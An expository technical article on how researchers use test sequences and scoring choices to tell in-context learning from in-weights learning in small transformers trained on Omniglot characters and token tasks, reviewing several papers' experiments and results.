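# Probes that separate in-context from in-weights learning in few-shot transformer experiments

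## A task that context and memory both solve

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, can get an answer from its weights or from its context. The weights are numerical parameters that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. The context is the input that comes before the prediction. Suppose someone types three English words with their translations into an invented language, then repeats one of the English words. A language model will usually give the right translation, although its training text contained nothing in the invented language. This is in-context learning (ICL). When the same model is simply asked for the capital of France and answers correctly, it relies on in-weights learning (IWL), because training stored the association in its weights.

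These two cases are easy to sort because the invented language is new to the model and the question about France comes with no hints. Most inputs are harder to sort. When a prompt contains an answer that the model has also memorised, we can't tell from a correct reply which source the model used. Researchers therefore study small transformers on artificial labelling tasks, where they control both what the network could have memorised and what the context offers. The best-known of these tasks is deliberately designed so that the model can get the answer from either source.

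### The Omniglot task

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked why language models learn ICL when nobody designs their training to produce it. They suspected that the statistics of the training data were the cause, so they built a dataset whose statistics they could change. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes Omniglot as a tool for studying how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example.

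Omniglot has 1,623 characters, with 20 drawings of each by 20 different people. Each character is a *class*, each drawing is an *exemplar*, and every class gets an integer as its label. A training sequence consists of eight exemplar-label pairs (the context) and then one more exemplar without a label (the *query*). An image network turns each drawing into a vector, a 12-layer transformer processes the 17 items in order, and the output is a probability for every label in the task. Training lowers the loss

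$$L = -\log p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_8, y_8, x_q),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_8$ are the context exemplars, $y_1$ to $y_8$ their labels, $x_q$ the query and $y$ its correct label. The loss is small when the network puts most of its probability on the right label. It contains no term for how the network got there.

The labels are fixed: if a character carries the label 23 in the first sequence, it still carries 23 millions of sequences later. And many or all of the sequences are *bursty*, which means that the context contains examples of the query's own class. Chan and colleagues took this from natural text, where a rare name tends to turn up several times in one passage and then not again for a long while. In their bursty sequences the query's class occurs three times in the context. So does one other class, the distractor, and two unrelated pairs fill the remaining places. (Without the distractor,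 the network could get every answer right by repeating the most frequent label in the context, without comparing the query to anything. With it, that trick is no better than a coin toss.)

Chan and colleagues mostly mixed bursty sequences with sequences whose contents they drew at random, and stopped after 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, made every sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same set-up, also with all sequences bursty, to compare ways of building a deep network out of a shallow one.

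Earlier few-shot training, in which a network practises classifying from a handful of examples, avoided fixed labels to rule out memorisation. *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) also used Omniglot, but reshuffled the labels in every episode, a self-contained run of examples. A character with label 3 in one episode might have label 5 in the next, so the network could do well only by retaining the character-label pairs from the current episode. When a character first appeared, the network could do little more than guess. On characters held back from training, with five classes per episode, it correctly labelled 36.4 percent of first appearances, 82.8 percent of second appearances and 98.1 percent of tenth appearances. A feedforward baseline, which has no store for earlier items, stayed near the 20 percent expected from guessing.

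When labels are reshuffled in every sequence, a network can succeed only by using its context, so researchers don't need a separate test of whether a successful network does. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* includes this version as a comparison, training some networks on fixed labels and others on labels 0 and 1 that are reassigned in every sequence. Reshuffling shows that a network can learn from context when it must, but Chan and colleagues wanted to see whether a network would do so when it could also solve the task from memory. That is closer to a language model's situation, since words keep most of their meaning from one document to the next.

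### Two routes to the label 23

Take a character X whose label is always 23 and a character Y whose label is always 24. With two further characters, A and B, they can make up a bursty training sequence like this one, which puts the pairs of an example in the 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues in a different order:

Y 24, X 23, A 0, X 23, Y 24, B 1, X 23, Y 24, X ?

A network can solve this task by in-context learning (ICL), which here means predicting the query's label from the exemplar-label pairs in the context. It compares the last drawing with the earlier ones, finds three that show the same character, X, and copies their label, 23. The network can also solve the task by in-weights learning (IWL), which means predicting the label from an exemplar-label association stored in its weights, without using the context. The weights associate X with 23, so the answer is the same. The two methods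 agree for every trained character because the labels in the context are always the ones that the weights could have stored.

Both definitions are narrower than their names suggest, because they concern only where the pairing of character and label comes from. ICL in this sense still relies on the weights, since the skill of recognising two people's drawings as the same character is stored in the weights of the image network. Singh and colleagues warn that the two are often hard to separate cleanly. A network could also arrive at 23 in a way that fits neither definition. For instance, it could use its stored associations only to choose among the labels in the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) named this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

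So perfect training accuracy is compatible with any of these. Testing the network on new sequences, the usual way to catch memorisation, doesn't help here, because practically every training sequence is already new. With 1,600 classes there are more than $10^{27}$ possible bursty sequences, by the 2023 paper's estimate, and 50 million steps of 32 sequences each cover only 1.6 billion. The pairs of drawing and label do repeat. The 1,600 classes have 32,000 drawings between them, so over a run of that length each drawing is the query about 50,000 times, always with the same label. A network that has memorised all 32,000 pairs will therefore do well on a new bursty sequence, and so will one that has memorised none but matches drawings well.

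The loss might differ slightly depending on which strategy the model uses. Singh and colleagues conjecture that matching against the context is always a little imprecise, because attention (the operation by which a transformer weighs the items in its input) always gives some weight to the wrong items. Using a memorised label would then produce a slightly lower loss. Even if they are right, this would only explain why training might favour memorisation in the long run, and a loss curve still wouldn't show which solution the model is currently using. In their runs, the loss kept falling while accuracy on an in-context test first rose and then fell.

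### Sequences on which the strategies disagree

Let $f_C(s)$ be the label that pure ICL gives on a sequence $s$, and let $f_W(s)$ be the label that pure IWL gives. The sequence can separate the two strategies only if $f_C(s) \neq f_W(s)$, or if one strategy gives no answer. Fixed labels and burstiness together guarantee that $f_C(s) = f_W(s)$ for every sequence that training can produce. Any sequence that separates the strategies must therefore lie outside the training data, however the test is designed.

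(Strictly, it follows when every training sequence is bursty. In a mixture, a random sequence rarely contains the query's class, so the context is no use and only the weights can supply the label. A network with pure ICL would get these sequences wrong, and its training loss would show it. Singh and colleagues point out that in such mixtures the standard test for IWL resembles part of the training data, and they give this as the reason why accuracy on it is so much higher there.)

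Failure on a probe is hard to interpret, because the network may lack the ability being tested, or the unfamiliar arrangement of the sequence may disrupt an ability it has. In the all-bursty runs of 2023, accuracy was 100 percent on training sequences but rose very slowly on the IWL test, and the paper attributes the gap to the unfamiliar form of the test sequences. Success is easier to interpret. If a network scores well above chance on a sequence where only one of the candidate strategies gives the right label, it is using something like that strategy. This conclusion depends on the list of candidates being complete, because a network can also pass by using a hybrid strategy that nobody considered.

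The same reasoning applies to learners other than transformers. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) applies it to category learning with figures that vary in shape and colour. The learner sees labelled examples, none of them a green circle, and then has to call a green circle either a "dax" or a "fep". The examples are consistent with either label, so the choice shows the learner's bias. Chan and colleagues also call what they measure a "bias", because neither ICL nor IWL is the correct way to do their task.

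"Probe" here means a test sequence of this kind, together with the label that the network outputs for it. In interpretability research, the word more often means a small classifier trained on a network's activations to find out what information they carry. Other papers also use the word for behavioural tests. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), for example, trains a small transformer to complete pairs of tokens and tracks it with an "ICL probe" made up entirely of rare tokens and an "IWL probe" made up of common tokens, with the relevant pair missing from the context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) uses a probe for each kind of learning and a separate diagnostic for blind copying of labels from the context.

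Most probing on the Omniglot task uses five types of test. The table starts with the training sequence for comparison. P and Q are characters that never occur in training.

| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23 and Y 24, three times each, plus A 0 and B 1 | X | 23 | 23 |
| Novel-class test | P 0 and Q 1, four times each | P | 0 | none |
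| Neutral-label test | X 0 and Y 1, four times each | X | 0 | 23 |
| Swapped-label test | X 24 and Y 23, four times each | X | 24 | 23 |
| Absent-class test | other characters with their usual labels, neither X nor 23 among them | X | none | 23 |
| Label-available test | as in the absent-class test, but with 23 beside an unrelated character | X | none | 23 |

The assignment of 0 and 1 changes at random from sequence to sequence, so a network cannot learn to prefer either. Papers use other, inconsistent names for these tests. Chan and colleagues measure ICL with novel classes by default, whereas the "ICL evaluator" in the 2023 and 2025 papers relabels trained classes. The swapped-label test is called "flipped-ICL" in the 2023 paper and "Flip" in the 2025 paper. The label-available test was first called "IWL-copy-available" and later the "CIWL" evaluator.

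### Presence, dominance and mechanism

Researchers use these tests to answer different questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the network has an ability at all, such as labeling a query from its context when nothing else would work. The novel-class test helps answer this for context-based labeling, because a character absent from training has no stored label to compete with the one in the context. The absent-class test serves the same purpose for IWL. Neither test shows what the network does on a bursty training sequence, where both abilities would apply.

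*Dominance* refers to which strategy determines the output when the two conflict. The swapped-label test is the natural way to measure it, because the context gives 24, memory gives 23, and the network can output only one of them. A strategy can be present without being dominant. Chan and colleagues found this in networks trained on a few common classes and many rare ones. These networks did very well on the novel-class test when the researchers compared only the outputs for the two labels in the context. They did relatively worse when every label in the task was allowed, because they were less likely to output a label from the context. The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues reports a similar, long overlap. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, their network scored above chance on both the neutral-label test and the label-available test, while its answers on the swapped-label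 test shifted from the context's label towards the memorised one.

Test sequences alone can't identify the *mechanism*, the circuit inside the network that produces the answer, because differently wired networks may give the same outputs. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same bursty data as their two-layer one, and it learned to pass the label-available test just as well. Yet when they disabled the attention heads in the first layer of the two-layer network, its performance dropped sharply. This showed that the two-layer network had come to depend on passing information from one layer to the next, which a one-layer network cannot do.

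## Few-shot tests on classes never seen in training

For the novel-class test, researchers set some Omniglot characters aside before training. To build one test sequence, they pick two of these characters and take four drawings of each. They randomly label one character 0 and the other 1. They then shuffle the eight drawing-label pairs and add a query, which is a drawing of one of the two characters, also chosen at random.

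Chan and colleagues compare only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance accuracy is one half. A network that always answers 0, or always repeats the most recent label, does no better. Counting labels doesn't help, because each occurs four times. To beat chance, the network has to match the query to the earlier drawings of the same character and use their label.

Because guessing already earns 50 percent, the scores look better than they are. If a network matches correctly on a share $m$ of the sequences and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

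$$m + \frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1+m}{2},$$

so 75 percent would mean that matching works on only half of the sequences.

### How the training data changed the score

The test is standard in few-shot research, but Chan and colleagues gave it to networks trained on fixed labels. They changed one property of the training data at a time, then measured accuracy on held-out characters and, separately, on an absent-class test that networks can solve only from memory. Most later probes derive from this design, and some recent work, such as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, still measures ICL on held-out characters.

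They first varied the share of bursty sequences. When the context contained the query's class more often, the networks did better on held-out characters and worse on the absent-class test. At low shares, accuracy on held-out characters could rise early in a run and then fall. Singh and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the networks can solve many of those training sequences only from memory.

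Chan and colleagues next varied the number of classes, keeping 90 percent of the sequences bursty. Going from 100 classes to 1,600 raised accuracy on held-out characters and lowered it on the absent-class test. Even after the same number of exposures per class, the networks with 1,600 classes were much slower to memorise characters than networks with fewer classes, so the lower accuracy was not simply due to seeing each character less often. To go beyond the size of Omniglot, they rotated the drawings by quarter turns and mirrored them, which turned each character into eight classes and 1,600 classes into 12,800. Accuracy on held-out characters rose further. They note that this last step has a confound, because some characters look the same after a rotation or a reflection, so nearly identical images ended up with different labels.

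Giving an image several possible labels is enough to push a network towards using the context. In another experiment, Chan and colleagues gave every character a set of possible labels, picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout that sequence. They took the idea from words with more than one meaning, which usually keep a single meaning within a passage. Accuracy on held-out characters rose with the number of labels per character. This makes sense because the weights can at best store the set of possible labels, while a bursty context shows which one applies.

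The last property was variation within a class. In the easiest condition, every occurrence of a character was the same image. In the intermediate ones, the researchers added random noise to the pixels, and in the hardest they used all 20 drawings by different people. Greater variation tended to raise accuracy on held-out characters, which surprised them, because it makes recognition harder for both strategies. It evidently hurt memorisation more than it hurt matching. (The effect has a ceiling, because a network that can't tell that two drawings show the same character can't match them either.)

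Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item and carry a running summary forward, on the same data. None of them scored above chance on held-out characters, whatever the learning rate and warm-up schedule. The transformers did at least as well as the recurrent networks on the absent-class test, so a stronger bias towards in-weights learning can't explain the recurrent networks' failure. Both kinds of network used the same type of image encoder, so poor character recognition is also an unlikely explanation.

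### What a high score rules out

A score well above 50 percent can't come from recalling the query's label, because P had no label in training. It can't come from recalling a similar character either. If P looks like a trained character whose label is 0, the model may favour 0, but the coin toss makes 0 the wrong answer half the time. The hybrid strategy, CIWL, can't produce such a score either, because nothing in the weights links P to its assigned label.

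Tests on held-out characters also rule out a narrow kind of context use. A network could learn a separate rule for each trained character, such as "if X occurred earlier, copy the label after it". A set of 1,600 such rules would solve every bursty training sequence and would also work on trained characters with new labels, but it would fail on held-out characters. Chan and colleagues therefore cite their results against the view that language models don't really learn from context and only draw on examples from training. Strictly, the results show that data with some of the properties of language can produce such learning in a small transformer, not that any particular language model has it.

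This test pairs new characters with the labels 0 and 1, which the network learned to output for other characters during training. Chan and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder, if anything, because the network must overcome the associations that the two labels already have. They may well be right, but the test doesn't show whether the network could copy a label it had never output before. Testing this would require a different model, and they suggest sharing one set of label vectors between input and output, or composing new labels from familiar parts.

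Chan and colleagues made sure that the held-out set contained no rotated or mirrored versions of training images. If a character and its mirror image count as two classes, a random split could put one in training and the other in the test, so the "new" character would consist of shapes the network had already trained on. With 1,600 of Omniglot's 1,623 characters in training, at most 23 original characters remain for the test, so the scores come from a fairly small sample of new shapes.

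Even a perfect score shows only that ICL is present, not that it is dominant. A network that answers from memory whenever it recognises a character, and from context whenever it doesn't, would get 100 percent on held-out characters while relying on memory for every training sequence. Chan and colleagues use the word "bias" for their measurements. The word fits their tests on trained characters, but not P, which has no trained label that a network could prefer.

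### When the image network is at fault

A low score is much harder to interpret because matching has two stages, and either could fail. An image network (the encoder) turns the drawings into vectors, and the transformer's attention then compares those vectors. In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the encoder was trained from scratch along with the transformer, on the training characters alone. It could learn to tell those characters apart very well but lose details that matter only for other characters. Two drawings of P might then get very different vectors, or P and Q might get nearly the same one. Accuracy would drop towards 50 percent even if the attention worked perfectly.

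A falling curve on held-out characters could mean that the network has lost the ability to learn from context or to encode new characters properly. Within the 500,000 steps of the 2022 runs, the encoder can't have been much of a problem, because scores on trained characters with new labels were only slightly higher than scores on held-out characters. This may not hold for runs a hundred times as long.

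One remedy is to freeze the encoder. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained a two-layer transformer on just 50 Omniglot characters, with labels that changed from sequence to sequence, and ran two separate tests. Sequences with 100 unseen characters tested whether the network could find the matching exemplar. Sequences with familiar labels in pairings held out of training tested whether it could copy the label it found. The network did well on both. This shows that matching can extend from a few characters to many unfamiliar ones with a frozen encoder, though the task was easier than the one from 2022 because each character had only one drawing, so the network could match identical images.

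In their 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues again used a frozen encoder, this time with fixed labels and a long training run. Accuracy on trained characters relabelled 0 and 1 still rose and then fell, so the decline does not require a changing encoder, though one may add to it. In the 2023 experiments, penalising large weights in the image network alone softened the decline, but penalising them in the attention layers alone did not. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that memorised labels compete with ICL and that the penalty holds memorisation back. Another possible explanation is that the penalty makes the encoder specialise less, which keeps the drawings easier to match.

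### New tokens instead of new drawings

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Process Learning*, examined the same problem with tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A token has no pixels to encode, so the model looks up its vector, called an embedding, in a table whose entries start out random and change during training. A token that never occurs in training keeps its random entry. They took up the problem because of reports that otherwise capable language models give bizarre answers when asked to repeat a token that was very rare in training.

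A model has *conditional ICL* if it can solve a task from context when all the embeddings are ones it learned. It has *structural ICL* if it can still do so after random vectors replace the embeddings $z_i$ at a chosen set of positions $I$ in the sequence $z_1, \ldots, z_n$. Conditional ICL doesn't imply structural ICL, because a model's method of using context may depend on information in the learned embeddings that random vectors lack.

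Anand and colleagues' closest comparison with the Omniglot work kept its format of eight pairs and a query but replaced the characters with 1,600 tokens. Each token had a label, but a small proportion of the mappings were ambiguous, so memory was slightly unreliable. A four-layer transformer learned the token embeddings together with its other weights. They then tested it on few-shot sequences with labels 0 and 1, using either familiar tokens or unseen ones, which were random vectors. Accuracy on the unseen tokens rose early in training and then abruptly fell to chance, while accuracy on familiar tokens stayed high. They found this pattern with 80, 95 and 100 percent bursty sequences, with more and less ambiguity, and with both even and skewed token frequencies. Someone who ran only the test with unseen tokens would have concluded that ICL had disappeared, although the network could still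 label familiar tokens from context.

Most of their experiments on small networks use a toy grammar instead. The network reads "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by one of the two content words as a query. If the query is the noun, the correct output is "happy dog dog", and if it is the adjective, the output is "happy happy happy". The network must determine whether the query is a noun or an adjective. It can use the word's position, because the adjective always comes right after "is", or it can memorize the answer for each of the 10,000 words. A proportion $\varepsilon$ of the words can be either, so memorization alone reaches an accuracy of at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$, or 95 percent at the usual setting of 10 percent. Without any ambiguous words, the networks never developed a solution that used the context.

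In this grammar, too, accuracy on unseen tokens peaked early and then fell to zero. To check whether the networks still used context for familiar words, Anand and colleagues put nouns in adjective positions and adjectives in noun positions, as in "happy is dog". Under most word-frequency distributions, the networks still relied on position in at least some of these sentences. The exception was a strongly skewed distribution, under which they memorised the common words, stopped using context altogether and failed on the rarest words. Accuracy on the training distribution still stayed high because rare words contribute little to it.

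The score of zero is hard to interpret because the correct output in this task contains the unseen tokens themselves. A network might classify the query correctly and still fail because it can't produce an unfamiliar token. The Omniglot task avoids this problem by using 0 and 1 as labels, so the drop to chance in the labelling experiment is the clearer result.

Anand and colleagues looked for the same pattern in BERT, a real language model that fills in missing words. For each version of BERT saved during training, they trained a small classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal activations. They then tested the classifier on sentences such as "The dog is happy" with both content words replaced by random vectors. It did well on early versions and fell to chance by the end of BERT's training. However, the classifier had learned from ordinary sentences, in which a word's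 identity usually indicates its part of speech. It may have come to rely on identity because that signal grew stronger, even if BERT still represented position somewhere.

One experiment tested Pythia-1.4B, a left-to-right text model, on syllogisms of the form "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are …". The score is the probability of the correct answer, Z, relative to Y. With ordinary letters, it rose to nearly perfect over training. With an unseen token as X, it rose early and then dropped below chance. GPT-2 large, an older model of the same type, scored only 2 percent with unseen tokens, far below what guessing would give, so it must have rated Y more likely than Z nearly every time. Y follows "all X are" in the first premise, so the model may have recognised the new token and copied what came after it, or it may have favoured Y because it occurs twice. These low scores show that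 the models handle unseen tokens differently from letters, but they are weak evidence that the models can't use context with them.

### Resetting the embeddings

If learned embeddings make a network neglect the context, erasing them should prevent this. Anand and colleagues adapted a method called *active forgetting*, which replaces the whole embedding table with new random values at regular intervals (every 1,000 steps in the grammar task) but keeps the network's other weights. In both small tasks, networks trained this way solved sequences with unseen tokens almost perfectly, and the ability no longer faded. However, they lost in-weights learning, because each reset erased whatever the embeddings had stored.

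A variant called *temporary forgetting* eventually stops the resets and lets the embeddings train normally. In the labelling task, the researchers reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps. Networks trained this way memorised the common tokens while still labelling unseen ones from context. In the grammar task, the variant also worked for the rarest words, on which an ordinary network had failed. Singh and colleagues had used a weight penalty to preserve ICL on familiar items, but networks trained with it here still performed poorly on rare and unseen tokens.

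They changed the method again for GPT-2 large, which was already trained. During 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia text, they replaced about a tenth of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restored the original embeddings after every step. The score on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2 to 92.7 percent, while the score with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3 to 92.3 percent. After the same amount of ordinary training, the unseen-token score was still well below chance.

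### Why unseen tokens fail when unseen characters don't

Chan and colleagues' networks did almost as well on held-out characters as on trained ones, but Anand and colleagues' networks dropped to chance on unseen tokens while still working on familiar ones. The most likely reason is that an unseen token differs much more from the training inputs than an unseen character does. A new Omniglot character consists of pen strokes, like all the others, and passes through an encoder that has processed thousands of drawings, so the resulting vector will usually resemble ones the transformer has handled before. An unseen token is a random vector, and no encoder brings it closer to the familiar ones.

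This would also explain why networks handle unseen tokens well at first. Early in training, every embedding is still close to its random starting value, so an unseen token looks much like any other. Later, the embeddings move. In the grammar task, Anand and colleagues found that nouns and adjectives had formed separate clusters, far from the region where random vectors lie. Accuracy on unseen tokens vanished when nouns and adjectives could be told apart by their embeddings alone.

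That timing can be read in two ways, because the clusters are both a form of memorisation and a change in what the inputs look like. The network may stop using position once it can rely on memory, but the reset experiments suggest that this isn't the full explanation. After temporary forgetting, the networks memorised the common tokens and could still handle unseen ones, so stored knowledge doesn't in itself destroy the ability. In GPT-2, the researchers left the embeddings unchanged, so the improvement came from changes in the rest of the network after practice with random vectors.

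Anand and colleagues also tested random vectors from two other distributions, one with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one with a much larger mean and spread than the starting values. Networks trained with resets generalised to some extent to the vectors with the large mean and spread, but not to arbitrary random vectors. They could use context with new vectors roughly like those the resets had given them, which is narrower than structural ICL, defined as covering arbitrary new tokens.

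The two set-ups also differ in how much a class varies. Each of the 1,600 tokens had only one embedding at any time, while each Omniglot character came in 20 drawings. Chan and colleagues found that less variation tends to weaken ICL on held-out characters, so fixed tokens may have let the network learn to match each token separately. But the 2024 experiment by Singh and colleagues also used one image per class, and its network did well on 100 new characters. The two results are hard to compare, because that network trained on changing labels and had nothing to memorise. A better test would give an ordinary network new tokens whose vectors resemble the trained embeddings, as a new character's vector resembles those of the old ones. Anand and colleagues used random vectors that lack this resemblance, so their results can't show whether the network failed to match new items or failed to process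 an unfamiliar kind of vector.

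## Few-shot tests on trained classes, and which answers are counted

A network may fail on new characters or tokens because it processes them badly, even if it uses the context correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on characters from training and changing only the labels. In the *neutral-label test*, characters X and Y, which are always labelled 23 and 24 in training, are labelled 0 and 1 instead. In an example from the 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues, the context contains four drawings of X labelled 0 and four of Y labelled 1, in mixed order. The query is another drawing of X, so the right answer is 0. The 2025 version by Singh and colleagues has only two pairs in the context.

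The labels 0 and 1 are neutral only in that they belong to trained characters other than X and Y. The choice of pair seems to matter little, since Singh and colleagues (2023) got much the same results with other pairs, such as 15 and 20.

Pure ICL gives 0 on the example above, and pure IWL gives 23. The hybrid strategy, CIWL, looks for X's stored label among the labels in the context. The context has only 0 and 1, so CIWL has to guess. A score above chance therefore requires using the context's pairing of character and label, as on the novel-class test. Unlike the novel-class test, this test can't rule out a separate copying rule for each trained character.

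### Trained and held-out characters compared

Chan and colleagues gave both tests to the same networks. They repeated the few-shot test on trained characters in four of their experiments, which varied the share of bursty sequences, the number of classes, the number of labels per class and the variation within a class. The results were very similar in pattern to those on held-out characters, with slightly higher accuracy.

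A gap between the two tests could have several causes. Trained characters benefit from an encoder that learned from them, and separate copying rules would also help with them, but their stored labels might interfere. Since the gap was small, either none of these effects mattered much or they cancelled out. Cancelling seems unlikely, because Chan and colleagues scored the answers in a way that meant stored labels could rarely lower the score. The simpler explanation is that the networks had learned a general way of matching drawings that worked on nearly any character.

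Singh and colleagues never state outright which characters they used for the main test in their long 2023 runs, where ICL rose and then fell. They write that they follow Chan and colleagues, whose default was held-out characters. But they also call the IWL answer on these sequences incorrect, which presupposes that the model learned labels for these characters in training, and their appendix example relabels a character that training had always paired with 23.

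The documentation for their code doesn't settle it either. The paper links to two repositories. The documentation for one, Google DeepMind's *Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, lists few-shot sequences built from common, rare or held-out characters, and a version that draws trained characters according to their frequency. The sample command for testing ICL uses held-out characters, but this documentation accompanies the 2022 paper, so the command is weak evidence about runs from the following year.

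Later work has found the decline with both trained and held-out characters. Singh and colleagues clearly used relabelled trained characters in 2025, and their networks lost accuracy late in training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports an early rise and a gradual decline on ten held-out characters, over 40 million steps. Whether the 2023 test characters were held out matters more for explaining the 2023 curves. If they were, an encoder that had specialised in the training set could account for some of the fall, but that explanation mostly doesn't apply if the characters came from training.

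Trained characters also provide a much larger sample. The 1,600 training characters form about 1.28 million different pairs for two-class tests. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) tests ICL on the 23 characters left over from Omniglot, which form 253 pairs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses ten held-out characters, which form only 45 pairs. Its 10,000 test sequences at each checkpoint give a precise score for those pairs, but ten characters may still not represent new characters in general.

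### Two ways to score the same output

For every query, the network computes a score for each label it can output, often 1,600 labels or more. The researcher then chooses which scores to compare. Under *all-label scoring*, the answer is the label with the highest score overall. Under *two-label scoring*, the answer is whichever of the two labels in the context has the higher score. The choice of scoring method doesn't affect the network's computation, which is already finished.

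On the neutral-label test the choice can reverse the result. Suppose that the right answer for X is 0 and that the network gives label 23 a score of 4, label 0 a score of 2 and label 1 a score of 1, with all other labels far below. A network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the probability of 23 is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.84.$$

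Label 0 gets about 0.11 and label 1 about 0.04. All-label scoring takes 23 as the answer and marks it wrong. Two-label scoring compares only 0 and 1, which gives label 0 a probability of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73,$$

and marks the answer right.

The score for 23 doesn't appear in the second formula. It could be 4 or 40, and the network would still pass. Two-label scoring thus silences the memorised label, whereas all-label scoring makes the context compete with it. (Memory can still do harm indirectly. If learning to recall 23 has weakened the part of the network that matches drawings, the scores for 0 and 1 will move closer together, and two-label accuracy will fall.)

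Two-label scoring also doesn't measure the margin between the labels. Label 0 counts as correct whenever it is more probable than label 1, so a network can score 100 percent while giving the two context labels together less than one percent of its probability. The score is therefore a sensitive test of whether the network has the ability at all, but a poor guide to how strongly the context affects its normal output.

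The relation between the two accuracies is exact. Let $z_r$ be the score of the right label, $z_w$ the score of the other label in the context, and $z_o$ the highest score among all labels outside the context. Leaving ties aside,

$$A_{\text{two}} = P(z_r > z_w), \qquad A_{\text{all}} = P(z_r > z_w \text{ and } z_r > z_o),$$

and so

$$A_{\text{two}} - A_{\text{all}} = P(z_o > z_r > z_w).$$

All-label accuracy cannot exceed accuracy measured over only the labels in the context. The difference is the share of sequences on which the network ranks the correct label highest among the context labels but ranks a label from outside the context above it, so reporting both accuracies shows how often this happens.

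Four imaginary networks show what each method can tell apart on the neutral-label test:

| Network | Two-label accuracy | All-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matches correctly and answers from the context | 100% | 100% |
| Matches correctly, but gives 23 a higher score | 100% | 0% |
| Copies one of the context labels at random | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores the context and recalls 23 | 50% | 0% |

A network that uses pure CIWL would resemble the random copier, because it picks only labels from the context but its weights store no preference between 0 and 1 for X. With two-label scoring alone, the first two networks look the same, and so do the last two. With all-label scoring alone, 50 percent accuracy could come from random copying, or from a network that matches perfectly but gives the memorized label half the time.

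### Chance levels

With two-label scoring, chance is one half no matter how many labels the network can output. This was one reason Chan and colleagues preferred it. Their experiments varied the number of classes from 100 to 12,800, so with all-label scoring the chance level and difficulty would have differed between conditions. They report all-label results in an appendix and warn against comparing them across conditions with different numbers of outputs.

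All-label scoring has two baselines. A network that guesses evenly among 1,600 labels is right 0.06 percent of the time, and one that copies a random label from the context is right 50 percent of the time. An accuracy of 40 percent would be hundreds of times higher than the first baseline but still below the second.

The absent-class test for IWL needs all-label scoring because the right label doesn't occur in the context, so papers usually measure ICL and IWL on different scales. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, for example, compares two outputs for ICL and all 1,623 outputs for IWL. An accuracy of 50 percent then means no ICL but a great deal of IWL, and any point where the two curves cross has no special meaning.

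The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on which labels are counted. At the end of a very long run, their network got 0.08 percent on the absent-class test with all-label scoring. Chance was about 0.008 percent, and they allow that the difference might be noise. To look for weak memory, they switched off all the attention heads, so the network could not use its context. They then scored it on the label-available test, where the correct label is in the context beside an unrelated character, and compared only the two context labels. It got 62.46 percent, against a chance level of 50. Both results are consistent with the same weak memory, because a network can often rank the right label above a random wrong one and still almost never rank it first among 12,800.

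### Training on skewed class frequencies

In the experiments so far, every character was equally common in training, and the networks of Chan and colleagues tended to develop either ICL or IWL at the expense of the other. Large language models have both. One way in which language differs from this training data is that a few words are very common and most are very rare, so Chan and colleagues tried giving characters the same kind of distribution. They ranked the classes from the most common to the least common and set the probability of the class with rank $x$ to

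$$p(x) = \frac{x^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} r^{-\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and the exponent $\alpha$ controls the skew. This is a *Zipfian* distribution. At $\alpha = 0$ all classes are equally common. At $\alpha = 1$ the second class is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern, with an exponent near 1.

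They used 12,800 classes and made 90 percent of the sequences bursty. For that number of classes, the formula gives these frequencies:

| Exponent | Share of the commonest class | Share of the ten commonest together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% |

At exponent 1, common classes appear often enough to memorise, while about nine in ten classes are rarer than they would be under an even distribution. Chan and colleagues expected the common classes to encourage IWL and the many rare ones to encourage ICL.

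They measured ICL on held-out characters with two-label scoring. They measured IWL separately on the ten most common classes and on the rest, which they called rare, and averaged the results over the last 100,000 of 500,000 training steps. With no skew, ICL was high and IWL was absent. As the skew exponent increased, ICL disappeared and IWL on the ten most common classes grew. That IWL dropped again at exponent 3, where the top three classes made up 97 percent of the data and the networks had little practice on the other seven. At exponent 1, both ICL and IWL on the common classes were high. IWL on the rare classes stayed at chance for every exponent.

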